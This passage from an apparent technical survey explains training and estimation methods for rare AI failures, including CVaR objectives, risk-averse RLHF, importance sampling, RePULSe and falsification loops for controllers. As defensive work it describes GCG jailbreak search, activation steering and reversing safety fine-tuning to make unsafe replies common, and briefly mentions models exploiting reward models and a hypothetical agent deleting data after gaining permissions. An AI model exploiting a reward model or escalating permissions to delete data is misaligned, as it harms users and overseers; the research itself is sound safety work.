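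With *c* = 5.5, the ordinary probability of exceedance is 10%, since only the loss of 9 is above *c*, and the buffered probability is 20%. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) splits the buffered probability into the probability of failure and the probability of a near-failure. The near-failure here is the example with a loss of 2, which is well below *c*.

The buffered probability has a formula much like the one for CVaR:

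minimum over *a* ≥ 0 of E[max(1 + *a*(*L* − *c*), 0)].

At *a* = 1/4, the 9 contributes 1.875, the 2 contributes 0.125 and the rest contribute nothing, so the average over ten examples is 0.2. For any *a*, the expression inside the average is at least 1 on every failure and never negative, so the result can't be lower than the ordinary probability. In effect, the formula replaces the yes-or-no failure test with a sloping line, which has a usable gradient, and uses the slope that gives the tightest bound. A developer could use the result directly as *p̂* in the penalty λ log *p̂*.

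The disadvantage is that the buffered probability depends on how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen. If the loss of 9 became 90, the ordinary probability of exceeding 5.5 would still be 10%, but the buffered probability would rise to 100%, because the mean of all ten losses would be 9.3, which is above 5.5. *Buffered environmental contours* (2019) describes this extra information about the tail as an advantage. That is true if worse failures do more harm, but it is a drawback when the loss scale is arbitrary, as with many automatic judges.

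When the tail is thin, the overestimate is mild, and it was less than threefold in the earlier example with normal margins. *Minimization of a Class of Rare Event Probabilities and Buffer Probabilities* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the two probabilities shrink at the same exponential rate for averages of many independent variables.

Requiring a buffered probability of at most α is the same as requiring a CVaR of at most *c*. However, *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* notes that minimising one leads to a different design than minimising the other. CVaR averages over the same share of cases throughout training, while the buffered probability concentrates on a smaller share as the model improves. This suits rare failures better, but it runs out of sampled cases sooner.

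### Estimating the tail from small batches

Neural networks train on small batches of examples, so a simple shortcut is to compute the CVaR of each batch and follow its gradient. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that the batch CVaR is, on average, too low an estimate of the CVaR over the full training distribution.

Suppose we draw batches of five at random from the ten losses, with replacement, and keep α = 0.2. The CVaR of a batch is then its largest loss. Only 41% of batches contain the 9, so the average batch CVaR is 4.4, below the true value of 5.5. With batches of ten, the average rises to 4.9. The gap arises because the true CVaR uses one threshold *t* for all the data, while each batch's CVaR uses the *t* that minimizes that batch's own value. The average of these separate minimums can't exceed the minimum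 of the average.

Levy and colleagues show that the error in estimating CVaR from a batch is at most on the order of *B*/√(α*n*), where *B* is the largest possible loss and *n* is the batch size. The bound is useless when α*n* is below 1. For example, if a loss is 1 with probability 10⁻⁶ and 0 otherwise, its CVaR at α = 10⁻⁶ is 1. But 99.9% of batches of 1,000 contain only zero losses, so the average estimate is about 0.001, a thousand times too low.

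The problem is minor when the tail is more common. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using handwritten and typed digits and ImageNet photographs. The error was negligible for nearly every batch size above 10. Batches of 50 to 5,000 came within 2% of the best training loss with 9 to 36 times less computation than using the full dataset at each step. On ImageNet, the robust objectives raised accuracy on the ten worst classes by about 4 points and lowered average accuracy by about 1 point.

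Learning a single *t* across all batches avoids the bias but makes the gradients very noisy. With α = 0.01 and batches of 100, an average of one example per batch has a loss above *t*. About 37% of batches have none, and the formula multiplies the gradient of each example above *t* by 100. Curi and colleagues found that an image classifier trained this way never passed 70% accuracy on its training data, while training on the mean loss reached 85% in nine passes through the data.

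Their alternative, AdaCVaR, learns which examples to sample. It starts with uniform sampling and gives an example more weight each time it has a high loss, up to the cap that defines CVaR. Hard examples then appear often with normal-sized gradients, instead of rarely with huge ones. AdaCVaR reached 85% in seven passes, and on three standard image datasets it matched the accuracy of ordinary training and had a lower CVaR. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still uses it as a baseline.

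Small tails still require a lot of computation whichever method one uses. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) notes that the variance of the gradient typically grows as the tail gets smaller, so the sample has to grow too. Levy and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, getting within ε of the best CVaR takes at least on the order of 1/(αε²) gradient evaluations, where α is the tail fraction. Reducing α from 5% to 10⁻⁷ multiplies this bound by 500,000.

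### Networks that fit every training example

A large neural network can drive the loss on every training example almost to zero. The mean, the CVaR and the tilted loss are then all about zero, so the network is close to optimal for each of them. Reweighting the examples has almost no effect, because the gradient of a weighted loss is a weighted sum of the examples' own gradients, which are also about zero.

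Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used group DRO in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. This method minimises the highest average loss among predefined groups. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and scales each example's gradient by its group's weight.

The experiments used three tasks in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. In Waterbirds, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the network has to identify blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and the smallest group has 1,521 of 206,175 examples. The training examples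 must be labelled by group, so the developer has to know about the misleading clue beforehand.

Accuracy on the worst group of the test set was:

| Training setup | Dataset | Mean loss | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
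| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

In the standard setup, both methods got at least 99% of the worst group's training examples right, which left group DRO almost nothing to optimise. It made no difference on CelebA and very little on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, worst-group accuracy rose by 17 points, although Sagawa and colleagues summarise the standard setup as showing no improvement.

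The large gains came with regularisation, meaning anything that stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. The methods tested were a much stronger penalty on large weights and early stopping. A network that can't fit every example will do poorly on some, and the objective determines which ones. Training on the mean loss gave poor accuracy on the smallest groups. Group DRO improved accuracy on those groups but lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 points in the early-stopping runs. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped.

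Even then, small groups did worse on new data than on training data. In the regularised Waterbirds model, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added a term to each group's loss, proportional to one over the square root of the group's size, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight is simpler and sometimes works. With all methods tuned, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a few points below group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, worse than training on the mean loss. Byrd and Lipton (2019) also found that reweighting has little effect on neural networks without regularisation.

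The same thing can happen with rare failures. Suppose the training data for the household assistant contains three messages that lead to the bleach reply. A large network can memorise safe answers to those three without necessarily making the failure rarer on other messages. The loss on the three messages is then zero, so giving them more weight has no effect.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models

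Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the model writes new replies at every step, so it has no fixed set of replies to memorise, although the prompts usually repeat.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which scores replies with a reward model trained on people's preferences between replies. At each step, their method, RA-RLHF, generates a batch of replies and eventually updates the model using only the lowest-scoring ones. The model also needs to see good replies to learn what they look like, so RA-RLHF starts from a model already fine-tuned on positive text and uses the full batch at first, then gradually shrinks the share it keeps to α.

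The RA-RLHF experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and potentially toxic texts in a non-toxic one. On the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score was −2.61 for plain GPT-2, −1.16 after standard RLHF and −0.44 after RA-RLHF. The standard deviations across three runs were about 0.4 and 0.5, so the size of the gain over RLHF is uncertain. On the two toxicity tasks, where higher scores are better, the score on the most toxic prompts rose from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83. In a single run with GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, RA-RLHF scored −1.11 on the negative reviews and RLHF scored −1.51. Text quality fell slightly. In one comparison, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary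 text, from 46.3 to 48.6.

These scores measure performance on difficult prompts rather than rare replies. A prompt that opens with an insult is difficult every time it appears. Chaudhary and colleagues rank replies across the whole batch, so the worst ones may be replies to the most difficult prompts.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the tail separately for each prompt, as the worst fraction α of the replies the model might give. They train one model that takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it should be. A second, small network predicts the threshold *t* for each prompt and each α. All replies scoring above the threshold get the same credit, so training does not reward improving them further. Replies below it lose credit in proportion to their shortfall, multiplied by 1/α.

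The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, and α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 during training. They then measured the model at values in between. On a test of harmful replies, where higher scores mean less harm, the averages over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of replies were:

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
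| RA-RLHF at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| A separate RA-RLHF model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One model for all α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on a narrow tail greatly improved the worst replies. RA-RLHF at α = 0.1 scored nearly three points higher on the worst 20% than RA-RLHF at α = 0.9, and no lower on the broader average. The last three rows differ by less than the variation between runs, which was about 0.2. On film reviews, however, the model at α = 0.1 scored lower on the worst 80% than the one at α = 0.9 (0.79 against 0.89), although the variation between runs was about 0.25.

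Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models producing these scores are imperfect substitutes for human judgment, and a model can learn to exploit them. They also had another language model, Gemma, compare the replies. On the harmfulness test at α = 0.2, it chose the separate RA-RLHF models over the single adjustable one in 56.4% of comparisons, and it never chose the model from before fine-tuning. They have no rule for choosing α. Their smallest training value, 0.1, is at the top of the range of 0.01 to 0.1 that they report as standard in energy planning.

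### What a 5% tail misses

Training on the worst 5% of losses gives the bleach failure twenty times its usual weight, but at *p* = 10⁻⁷ it still makes up a negligible two millionths of the tail. Lowering the tail fraction α to 10⁻⁷ would make the failure the whole tail, but only if the sample contained it.

A sample of a million messages usually doesn't contain the bleach message, and then no choice of α or τ helps, because reweighting can only change the influence of examples in the sample. An adversary could find the message only by reweighting the true input distribution. Group DRO has the same limit because it can't compute a loss for a group with no examples. The smallest groups in its experiments made up about 1% of the data, which made them roughly a hundred thousand times as common as the bleach failure.

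Curi and colleagues bound the difference between the sampled CVaR and the true one by a quantity proportional to 1/(α√*N*), where *N* is the number of examples. For losses between 0 and 1 and a million examples, that ratio is 0.02 at α = 5%. At α = 10⁻⁷ it is 10,000, so the bound is uninformative, because the difference cannot exceed 1.

Training on the worst 5% could still reduce rarer failures if they are more extreme versions of common ones. In the earlier example with a mean margin of 5, if the loss is minus the margin, the worst 5% of inputs have an average margin of 2.9, so nearly all of them are safe. Training to raise that average increases the mean margin or reduces the spread, and either change lowers *p*. Reducing the spread improves the 5% objective 2.1 times as much as raising the mean by the same amount, but for log *p* the ratio is five.

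The assistant's worst 5% of replies are probably vague or mistaken answers to hard questions, and may have little in common with the bleach failure. Improving them need not affect a dangerous reply that only an unusual phrasing triggers. Extreme-value methods also assume that common and rare cases belong to one smooth tail, but they express that assumption as an explicit formula. A CVaR score can improve steadily while the rate of the rarer failure stays the same, so it does not show when the assumption is wrong.

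## Training on failures found by importance sampling

Unlike the reweighting in the previous section, importance sampling can find failures missing from an ordinary sample, because it draws inputs from a second distribution, called the proposal.

### The estimate

Write *D*(*x*) for the probability of input *x* under the input distribution and *q*(*x*) for its probability under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

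*p* = Σ *D*(*x*) *C*(*M*(*x*)) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*D*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *C*(*M*(*x*)).

The sum on the right is an average over inputs drawn from *q*. A developer can therefore draw *n* inputs from the proposal, give each one the weight *w* = *D*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and compute

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ *C*(*M*(*x*ᵢ)).

The estimate *p̂* is unbiased, meaning its expected value is *p*, as long as the proposal assigns nonzero probability to every failing input that can occur under *D*.

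Suppose three phrasings trigger the bleach reply, and the proposal draws each of them 10% of the time:

| Phrasing | Probability under *D* | Probability under the proposal | Weight *w* | Share of *p̂* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 90% |
| B | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9% |
| C | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1% |

With importance sampling, about 300 of every 1,000 draws fail, and the importance weights bring the estimated failure probability back to 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling needs ten million draws on average to find one failure.

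A good proposal makes failures common and also keeps their weights fairly even. In the earlier example, the margin has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the proposal shifts the mean to 0, half of the draws fail, and estimating *p* to within 10% takes about 570 draws instead of 350 million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of such an estimate into two parts. One depends on how many of the proposal's draws are safe, and the other on how unevenly the weights are spread among the failures. In the example, the safe draws account for about 100 of the 570 draws and the uneven weights for the other 470. A failure with a margin of −1 gets about 150 times less weight than one at the boundary, so many of the failing draws contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

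The best proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability under *D*. Every weight would then equal *p*, so a single draw would give *p* exactly. But building this proposal requires already knowing *p*.

### Why lowering the estimate is close to adversarial training

Now differentiate the estimate. Take an assistant that picks its words at random, fix the message *x*, and let the proposal *q* generate the replies *y*. The weight on each reply is π(*y* | *x*)/*q*(*y* | *x*), where π is the assistant's own probability of giving that reply. Only π depends on the network's weights θ, so the score-function identity turns the gradient of the estimate into

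∇*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ *C*(*y*ᵢ) ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*).

Dividing by *p̂* gives the gradient of its logarithm:

∇ log *p̂* = Σ ωᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*), where ωᵢ = *w*ᵢ *C*(*y*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ⱼ *C*(*y*ⱼ).

The weight ωᵢ is zero for a safe reply, and the weights sum to one. The gradient is therefore a weighted average over the failing samples, and training to lower the estimate makes each sampled failure less likely in proportion to its weight.

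When an assistant always picks its top word, the proposal draws messages and the weights *D*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) don't depend on θ. The failure test then needs a smooth replacement *S*(*x*), as in the earlier section on gradients. The same steps give a weighted average of ∇ log *S*(*x*ᵢ). If the smoothing is narrow, nearly all the weight is on failures and near misses.

The formula supports Wu and Hilton's observation that training a model to lower such an estimate is nearly the same as adversarial training. Conversely, any method of searching for failures can serve as an importance sampler if one can compute the weights. Wu and Hilton demonstrated this by adapting Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that builds jailbreaks by swapping one prompt token at a time, into a random walk over inputs.

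The remaining difference from ordinary adversarial training is how the failures are weighted. If ordinary adversarial training found the three bleach phrasings, it would typically train on them equally, whereas the gradient of log *p̂* puts 90% of the weight on phrasing A. Once training has eliminated the failure on A, *p* is 10⁻⁸ and phrasing B makes up 90% of it, so most of the weight shifts to B without any change to the method. This order makes sense for protecting ordinary users, but less sense for defending against an attacker, who can send phrasing C as easily as A.

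Dividing by *p̂* cancels any constant factor in the weights, so only their relative sizes have to be right. But it introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the number of failing samples grows.

If none of the samples fails, the average has no terms, and a floor under *p̂* supplies no gradient. With a proposal that fails once in ten thousand draws, the model would learn nothing from about 90% of batches of 1,000, because they would contain no failures. Wu and Hilton point out that needing a failing sample makes the task at least as hard as the search in adversarial training. Their extreme example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

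### RePULSe, step by step

RePULSe, the method that Zhao and colleagues tested on two-token replies, puts this weighted average into the training of language models. Its second model serves as the proposal and can start as a copy of the main model. For each batch of prompts, training goes as follows:

1. The proposal writes several replies to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores the replies. Each reply gets the weight π/*q* × exp(−β × reward), where β is a positive constant, and the weights for each prompt are rescaled to sum to one.
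3. An update to the proposal makes it more likely to write the replies with large weights.
4. The main model writes its own replies to the same prompts, and standard reinforcement learning computes a gradient that favours those with above-average reward.
5. The main model's update combines that gradient with λ times the weighted average of ∇ log π over the proposal's replies, with the sign that makes those replies less likely.

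Step 5 is gradient descent on λ log *p̂* for each prompt, with the soft weights in place of the test *C*. Take four replies to one prompt:

| Reply | Reward | π/*q* | Share of the weight, β = 1 | Share of the weight, β = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −5 | 0.01 | 18% | 94% |
| 2 | −4 | 0.1 | 65% | 6% |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 16% | under 0.001% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.7% | practically 0 |

At β = 1, reply 2 gets most of the weight because it is almost as bad as reply 1 and much more typical of the main model. At β = 5, the reply with the lowest reward gets most of the weight. Zhao and colleagues generally got their best results with β between 5 and 30, though the right value depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. At these values, the method may emphasize likely failures less than the formula for *p* would.

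The proposal needs training because the main model produces fewer bad replies as it improves. Zhao and colleagues chose a training objective that heavily penalises the proposal for missing kinds of bad reply that should be common. The opposite choice would have let the proposal settle on one or two kinds, and the main model would then have learned to avoid only those. In a simpler version of the objective, when all the sampled replies to a prompt were identical, the update made that reply even more likely, so the proposal could collapse onto a single reply. The version they used makes no update in that case.

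They also tried a different loss for step 5, applying the ordinary reinforcement-learning rule to the bad replies. This rule raises the probability of replies that score above their batch's average. In a batch of bad replies, those are the less bad ones, and the model quickly learned to produce them. Lowering the probability of every sampled bad reply avoided this problem. However, that loss only discourages bad replies, so the standard reinforcement-learning term has to keep the other replies good. The best values of λ were usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values reduced average performance too much, and smaller ones had little effect on the bad replies.

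### What RePULSe achieved

Besides the two-token experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained two chat models on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. SmolLM-135M-Instruct has 135 million weights and gave replies of up to 20 tokens, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has about a billion weights and gave replies of up to 100 tokens. A reply counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama. They read replies to choose these cutoffs so that most replies below them were egregiously bad, and accepted that some bad replies would score above them.

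The experiments compared RePULSe with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, a reinforcement-learning variant that lowers the reward exponentially as replies get worse, and a version of RePULSe that used the main model as its own proposal. They measured average performance by the return, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Because of this penalty, the model with the highest return still gives a few bad replies, so any model that gives fewer must have a lower return. Once training has converged, the useful comparison is therefore how much return each method loses for a given reduction in bad replies.

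On Llama, RePULSe had the better trade-off. On SmolLM, it was better only where bad replies were rarest, the region that matters most here. Using CVaR instead of the share of bad replies led to similar conclusions. RePULSe was also somewhat more robust to GCG attacks, but that test covered only ten prompts.

The failures in these tests were much more common than the bleach failure. For the CVaR comparison, Zhao and colleagues chose tail fractions (0.01% for SmolLM and 0.3% for Llama) whose replies had rewards similar to those of the bad replies. This suggests that very roughly one in 10,000 SmolLM replies and three in 1,000 Llama replies were bad. At one in 10,000, the 50,000 test replies from each trained SmolLM would contain about five bad ones, although averaging over ten training runs reduces the noise. Therefore, only the two-token experiment, which used a single prompt, provides evidence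 that RePULSe can push a failure's probability far below what sampling can measure.

RePULSe also needs about twice as much computation per step, because both models write replies. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave every method the same number of samples, which meant the main model got half as many updates under RePULSe. It still did better than the other methods, and its lead grew when they equalised the updates. But its lead with equal samples depended on training having almost converged. With a weaker penalty, which slows convergence, RePULSe beat the standard methods when each made two passes through the prompts, but was far behind when the standard methods made four. Zhao and colleagues expect that RePULSe would eventually do better there too, but they did not have the computing power to check.

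They also raise two problems that concern larger models. The proposal has to keep finding new kinds of bad reply as the main model changes, which may be harder at scale. It may also have little to learn from if the original model already gives very few bad replies. The second problem is more serious for rare failures, since a deployed assistant that has been through safety training already gives very few bad replies. They also note that the proposal is, in a sense, a model trained to be harmful, and that a capable one could do damage if someone stole or leaked it.

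### Estimators that alter the model to make failures common

Three methods from 2026 build the proposal by altering the model under test. All of them measure how often a fixed model fails on a given prompt because of the random choice of words:

| Method | How it makes failures common | Models tested | Rarest failures checked | Saving over plain sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation steering | Shifts the model's internal activations | Five safety-trained open models | About 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
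| Iterative Unalignment | Adjusts the weights of a copy | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion weights) | About 10⁻⁹ | Over 800 times less computation for some events below 10⁻⁷ |
| ALE | Reverses the effect of safety fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B | A few times 10⁻⁵ | About 1,000 labelled replies instead of up to hundreds of thousands |

Angell and colleagues use activation steering, adding a vector to the activations that shifts the model towards unsafe replies. They then move the steered model closer to the original to keep the importance weights even. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. They also report far smaller estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹², but their reference counts used 10,000 replies per query, too few to confirm numbers that small.

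Iterative Unalignment, from Yang and colleagues, reaches much rarer failures. It adjusts the copy's weights to raise a surrogate score, a smooth quantity related to the failure, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original model. The surrogate doesn't have to define the failure. For example, if the failure is an AI agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting data, the surrogate could measure only how likely the agent is to issue a delete command. Training the proposal therefore requires no examples of the failure, whereas activation steering needs them to build its proposal.

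Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, it needed only 128 samples per estimate after training. On average, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The saving of over 800 times accounts for training the proposal, but it was measured on their most verifiable events, which concern whether particular tokens appear. Harmful behaviour is harder to capture in a surrogate. If the surrogate misses some of the ways a model can fail, the proposal is unlikely to find them.

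*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) starts from two versions of a model, one from before safety fine-tuning and one from after. In one example, the fine-tuning teaches Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens in a way that takes the same time whatever the tokens are. The failure is using an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret. The fine-tuning changed the probability of each possible next word, and ALE applies that change in reverse until the failure becomes common.

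ALE first chooses the strength of the reversal with a scan that needs no labels. It then labels one batch of about 1,000 replies and estimates how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with that strength. The estimate is the average, over the failing replies, of the derivative of each reply's log-probability with respect to the strength. This is the score-function identity again, with the reversal strength in place of the network's weights. Finally, ALE uses this slope to extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model's failure rate.

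Of the 41 extrapolated estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. Unlike importance sampling, the extrapolation assumes a constant slope. Importance sampling on the same batch was about as accurate for failures that took only one form. It was badly wrong for some failures that took several forms, in one case about 80 times too low, because the altered model rarely produced the forms that made up most of those failures' probability.

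None of the three groups trained a model to lower its own estimated failure probability. It is unclear whether anyone else has, and ALE dates only from October 2026. RePULSe is the closest precedent because it also pairs a model with a deliberately worse one, but it uses the pair for training and never reports *p̂*.

Training against these estimators would be harder than measuring with them, because the main model changes with every update and the proposal has to keep up. RePULSe does this with one small update to the proposal per step and four or five replies per prompt, far fewer than the 128 to 1,000 samples that the 2026 methods use for one estimate. Iterative Unalignment searches for a new proposal for each event and prompt, which would take a lot of compute to repeat throughout training. ALE relies on the direction of a past safety fine-tuning step, which would gradually become out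 of date with further training.

The accuracy figures also measure the error in *p̂* itself, while training depends on the gradient of log *p̂*. If one reply carries most of the importance weight, *p̂* might be off by a factor of ten, which a developer could tolerate in a training signal. But the gradient would then mostly train the model to avoid that one reply. Iterative Unalignment seems the most promising of the three to combine with a method like RePULSe, because its surrogate could help the proposal find failures in a model that is already fairly safe.

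## Retraining controllers and perception systems on failures found in simulation

Importance sampling tracks how likely each failure is, but engineers who build self-driving cars and aircraft software often skip that step. They run the system in a simulator, search for conditions under which it breaks its specification, retrain it on what they found, and search again. They call the search falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists falsification as one of three testing tasks, along with finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability *p*.

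The full loop has five steps:

1. Write the specification as a formal rule, such as "always stay at least 2 metres from the cyclist".
2. Give every simulated run a score for how close it came to breaking the rule.
3. Search the possible scenarios (weather, traffic, the other road users' behaviour) for runs with low scores.
4. Retrain the system on those runs.
5. Repeat the search on the retrained system.

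One failing run shows that the system is unsafe, but a search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence that it is safe. If *n* scenarios drawn at random from *D* produce no failures, the earlier 3/*n* bound on *p* applies, whereas a search that steers towards low scores gives no bound.

### Scoring a run

Suppose the simulator records a car's distance to a cyclist once a second. The score of a run is the smallest distance minus the threshold of 2 metres:

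| Run | Distances (metres) | Smallest distance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyclist turns off early | 9.0, 8.0, 7.5, 8.2, 9.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Cyclist rides steadily | 9.0, 6.0, 3.2, 2.4, 4.1 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Cyclist brakes | 9.0, 5.5, 2.6, 1.5, 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Engineers call this a robustness score. As *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, its sign shows whether the run satisfied the rule and its size shows by how much. It plays the same role as the margin in the earlier sections, so *p* is the probability of a negative score. A yes-or-no test gives the first two runs the same result, but the score shows that the second came much closer to failure. The search should therefore try similar scenarios, perhaps with the cyclist slowing down a little.

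Signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, extends the idea to more complicated specifications. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, "at some point" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two scores. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) describes an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. If it comes as close as 12 metres and never goes beyond 40, its score is 2.

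The minimum distance is awkward for gradient descent because it depends on only one instant, and which instant that is can change abruptly. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) uses a smooth version in one of its tasks, −(1/*b*) log Σ exp(−*b* × distance), with *b* = 100. For the steady cyclist this gives 2.40 metres, the same as the true minimum. With *b* = 1 it gives 1.89 metres, so a safe run would wrongly count as a violation.

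### Adding the failures to the training data

The simplest way to use a failure is to add it to the training set. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) did this for squeezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in road images. Its image generator pasted one to three cars onto a road background and varied 14 settings, including position, brightness and contrast. Because the generator placed the cars, it could label every image correctly.

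The network was trained on 1,500 generated images. On 750 ordinary test images, its precision (the share of reported cars that were real) and recall (the share of real cars that it reported) were both above 98%. An image counted as a failure if precision or recall on it fell below 75%. In a later test, random search found 103 failures in 10,000 tries, about 1%.

They then collected 1,500 failures with each of four search methods, and used half of each set for retraining and half for testing. The baseline was standard augmentation, which cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original images. On a mixture of the held-out failures, averaged over five experiments, the results were:

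| Training data | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| With standard augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With failures from random search | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| With failures from random search, kept a minimum distance apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| With failures from an evenly spaced search | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| With failures from a search that concentrates where it has already succeeded | 78.4% | 78.7% |

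Retraining on each set of failures improved precision more than standard augmentation did. But all the test images were failures of the original network, so the table doesn't show how many new failures the retrained networks had.

Dreossi and colleagues repeated the random search on the best network from each round. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They call this growing difficulty an informal measure of assurance. The search times also give a crude estimate of *p*, because the time random search needs to find a given number of failures is inversely proportional to the failure rate. If every search aimed for the same number of images and ran at the same speed, the failure rate fell at least eightfold over three rounds, from about 1% to roughly 0.1%. Accuracy on the ordinary test images stayed above 98%.

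Some of the old failures returned. The best second-round network had a precision of 86.5% on the first round's failures, and the best third-round network had 83.8%.

They also tabulated what the failures had in common. In one set of 500, the network often missed white cars driving away from the camera on forest roads. Restricting the search to common features like these raised the number of failures found per 10,000 tries from 103 to 329, and retraining on 250 of these images worked about as well as retraining on 750 random failures. The restricted search resembles sampling from the proposal distribution in importance sampling, but without the weights it can't be used to estimate *p*.

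This method needs a correct answer for every failure. When a car crashes, there is no label for what it should have done, and the mistake may have come long before the crash. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast to brake in time. By then every available action leads to a collision, so correcting the last one would not prevent the crash.

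### Weighting errors by their consequences

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) consider a perception network that estimates the state of the world and a fixed controller that acts on the estimate. For each state and each possible error, they calculate the cost likely to follow if the network makes that error now and keeps making errors at a typical rate. They use dynamic programming, which starts at the end of an encounter and works backwards.

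The cost can be an average over possible futures or a CVaR. Here α runs from 0 for the plain average to 1 for the worst case, the reverse of the convention used earlier for CVaR.

They use the resulting risk function in two ways. One adds it to the loss, so that training minimises the ordinary error plus λ times the risk of that error. The other changes the training data, sampling each state in proportion to the risk of the worst error there minus the risk of no error. The following numbers are invented, but they show how this works for an aircraft detector that might miss another plane:

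| Time to collision | Risk if the detector misses the plane | Risk if it sees the plane | Sampling weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 148 | 146 | 2 |
| 15 seconds | 145 | 45 | 100 |
| 40 seconds | 50 | 40 | 10 |

With 2 seconds left, a collision is almost certain whether or not the detector sees the plane, so training on such images helps little. With 40 seconds left, the detector will have more chances to see the plane. Most of the training therefore goes to the cases in between, where there is just enough time to act.

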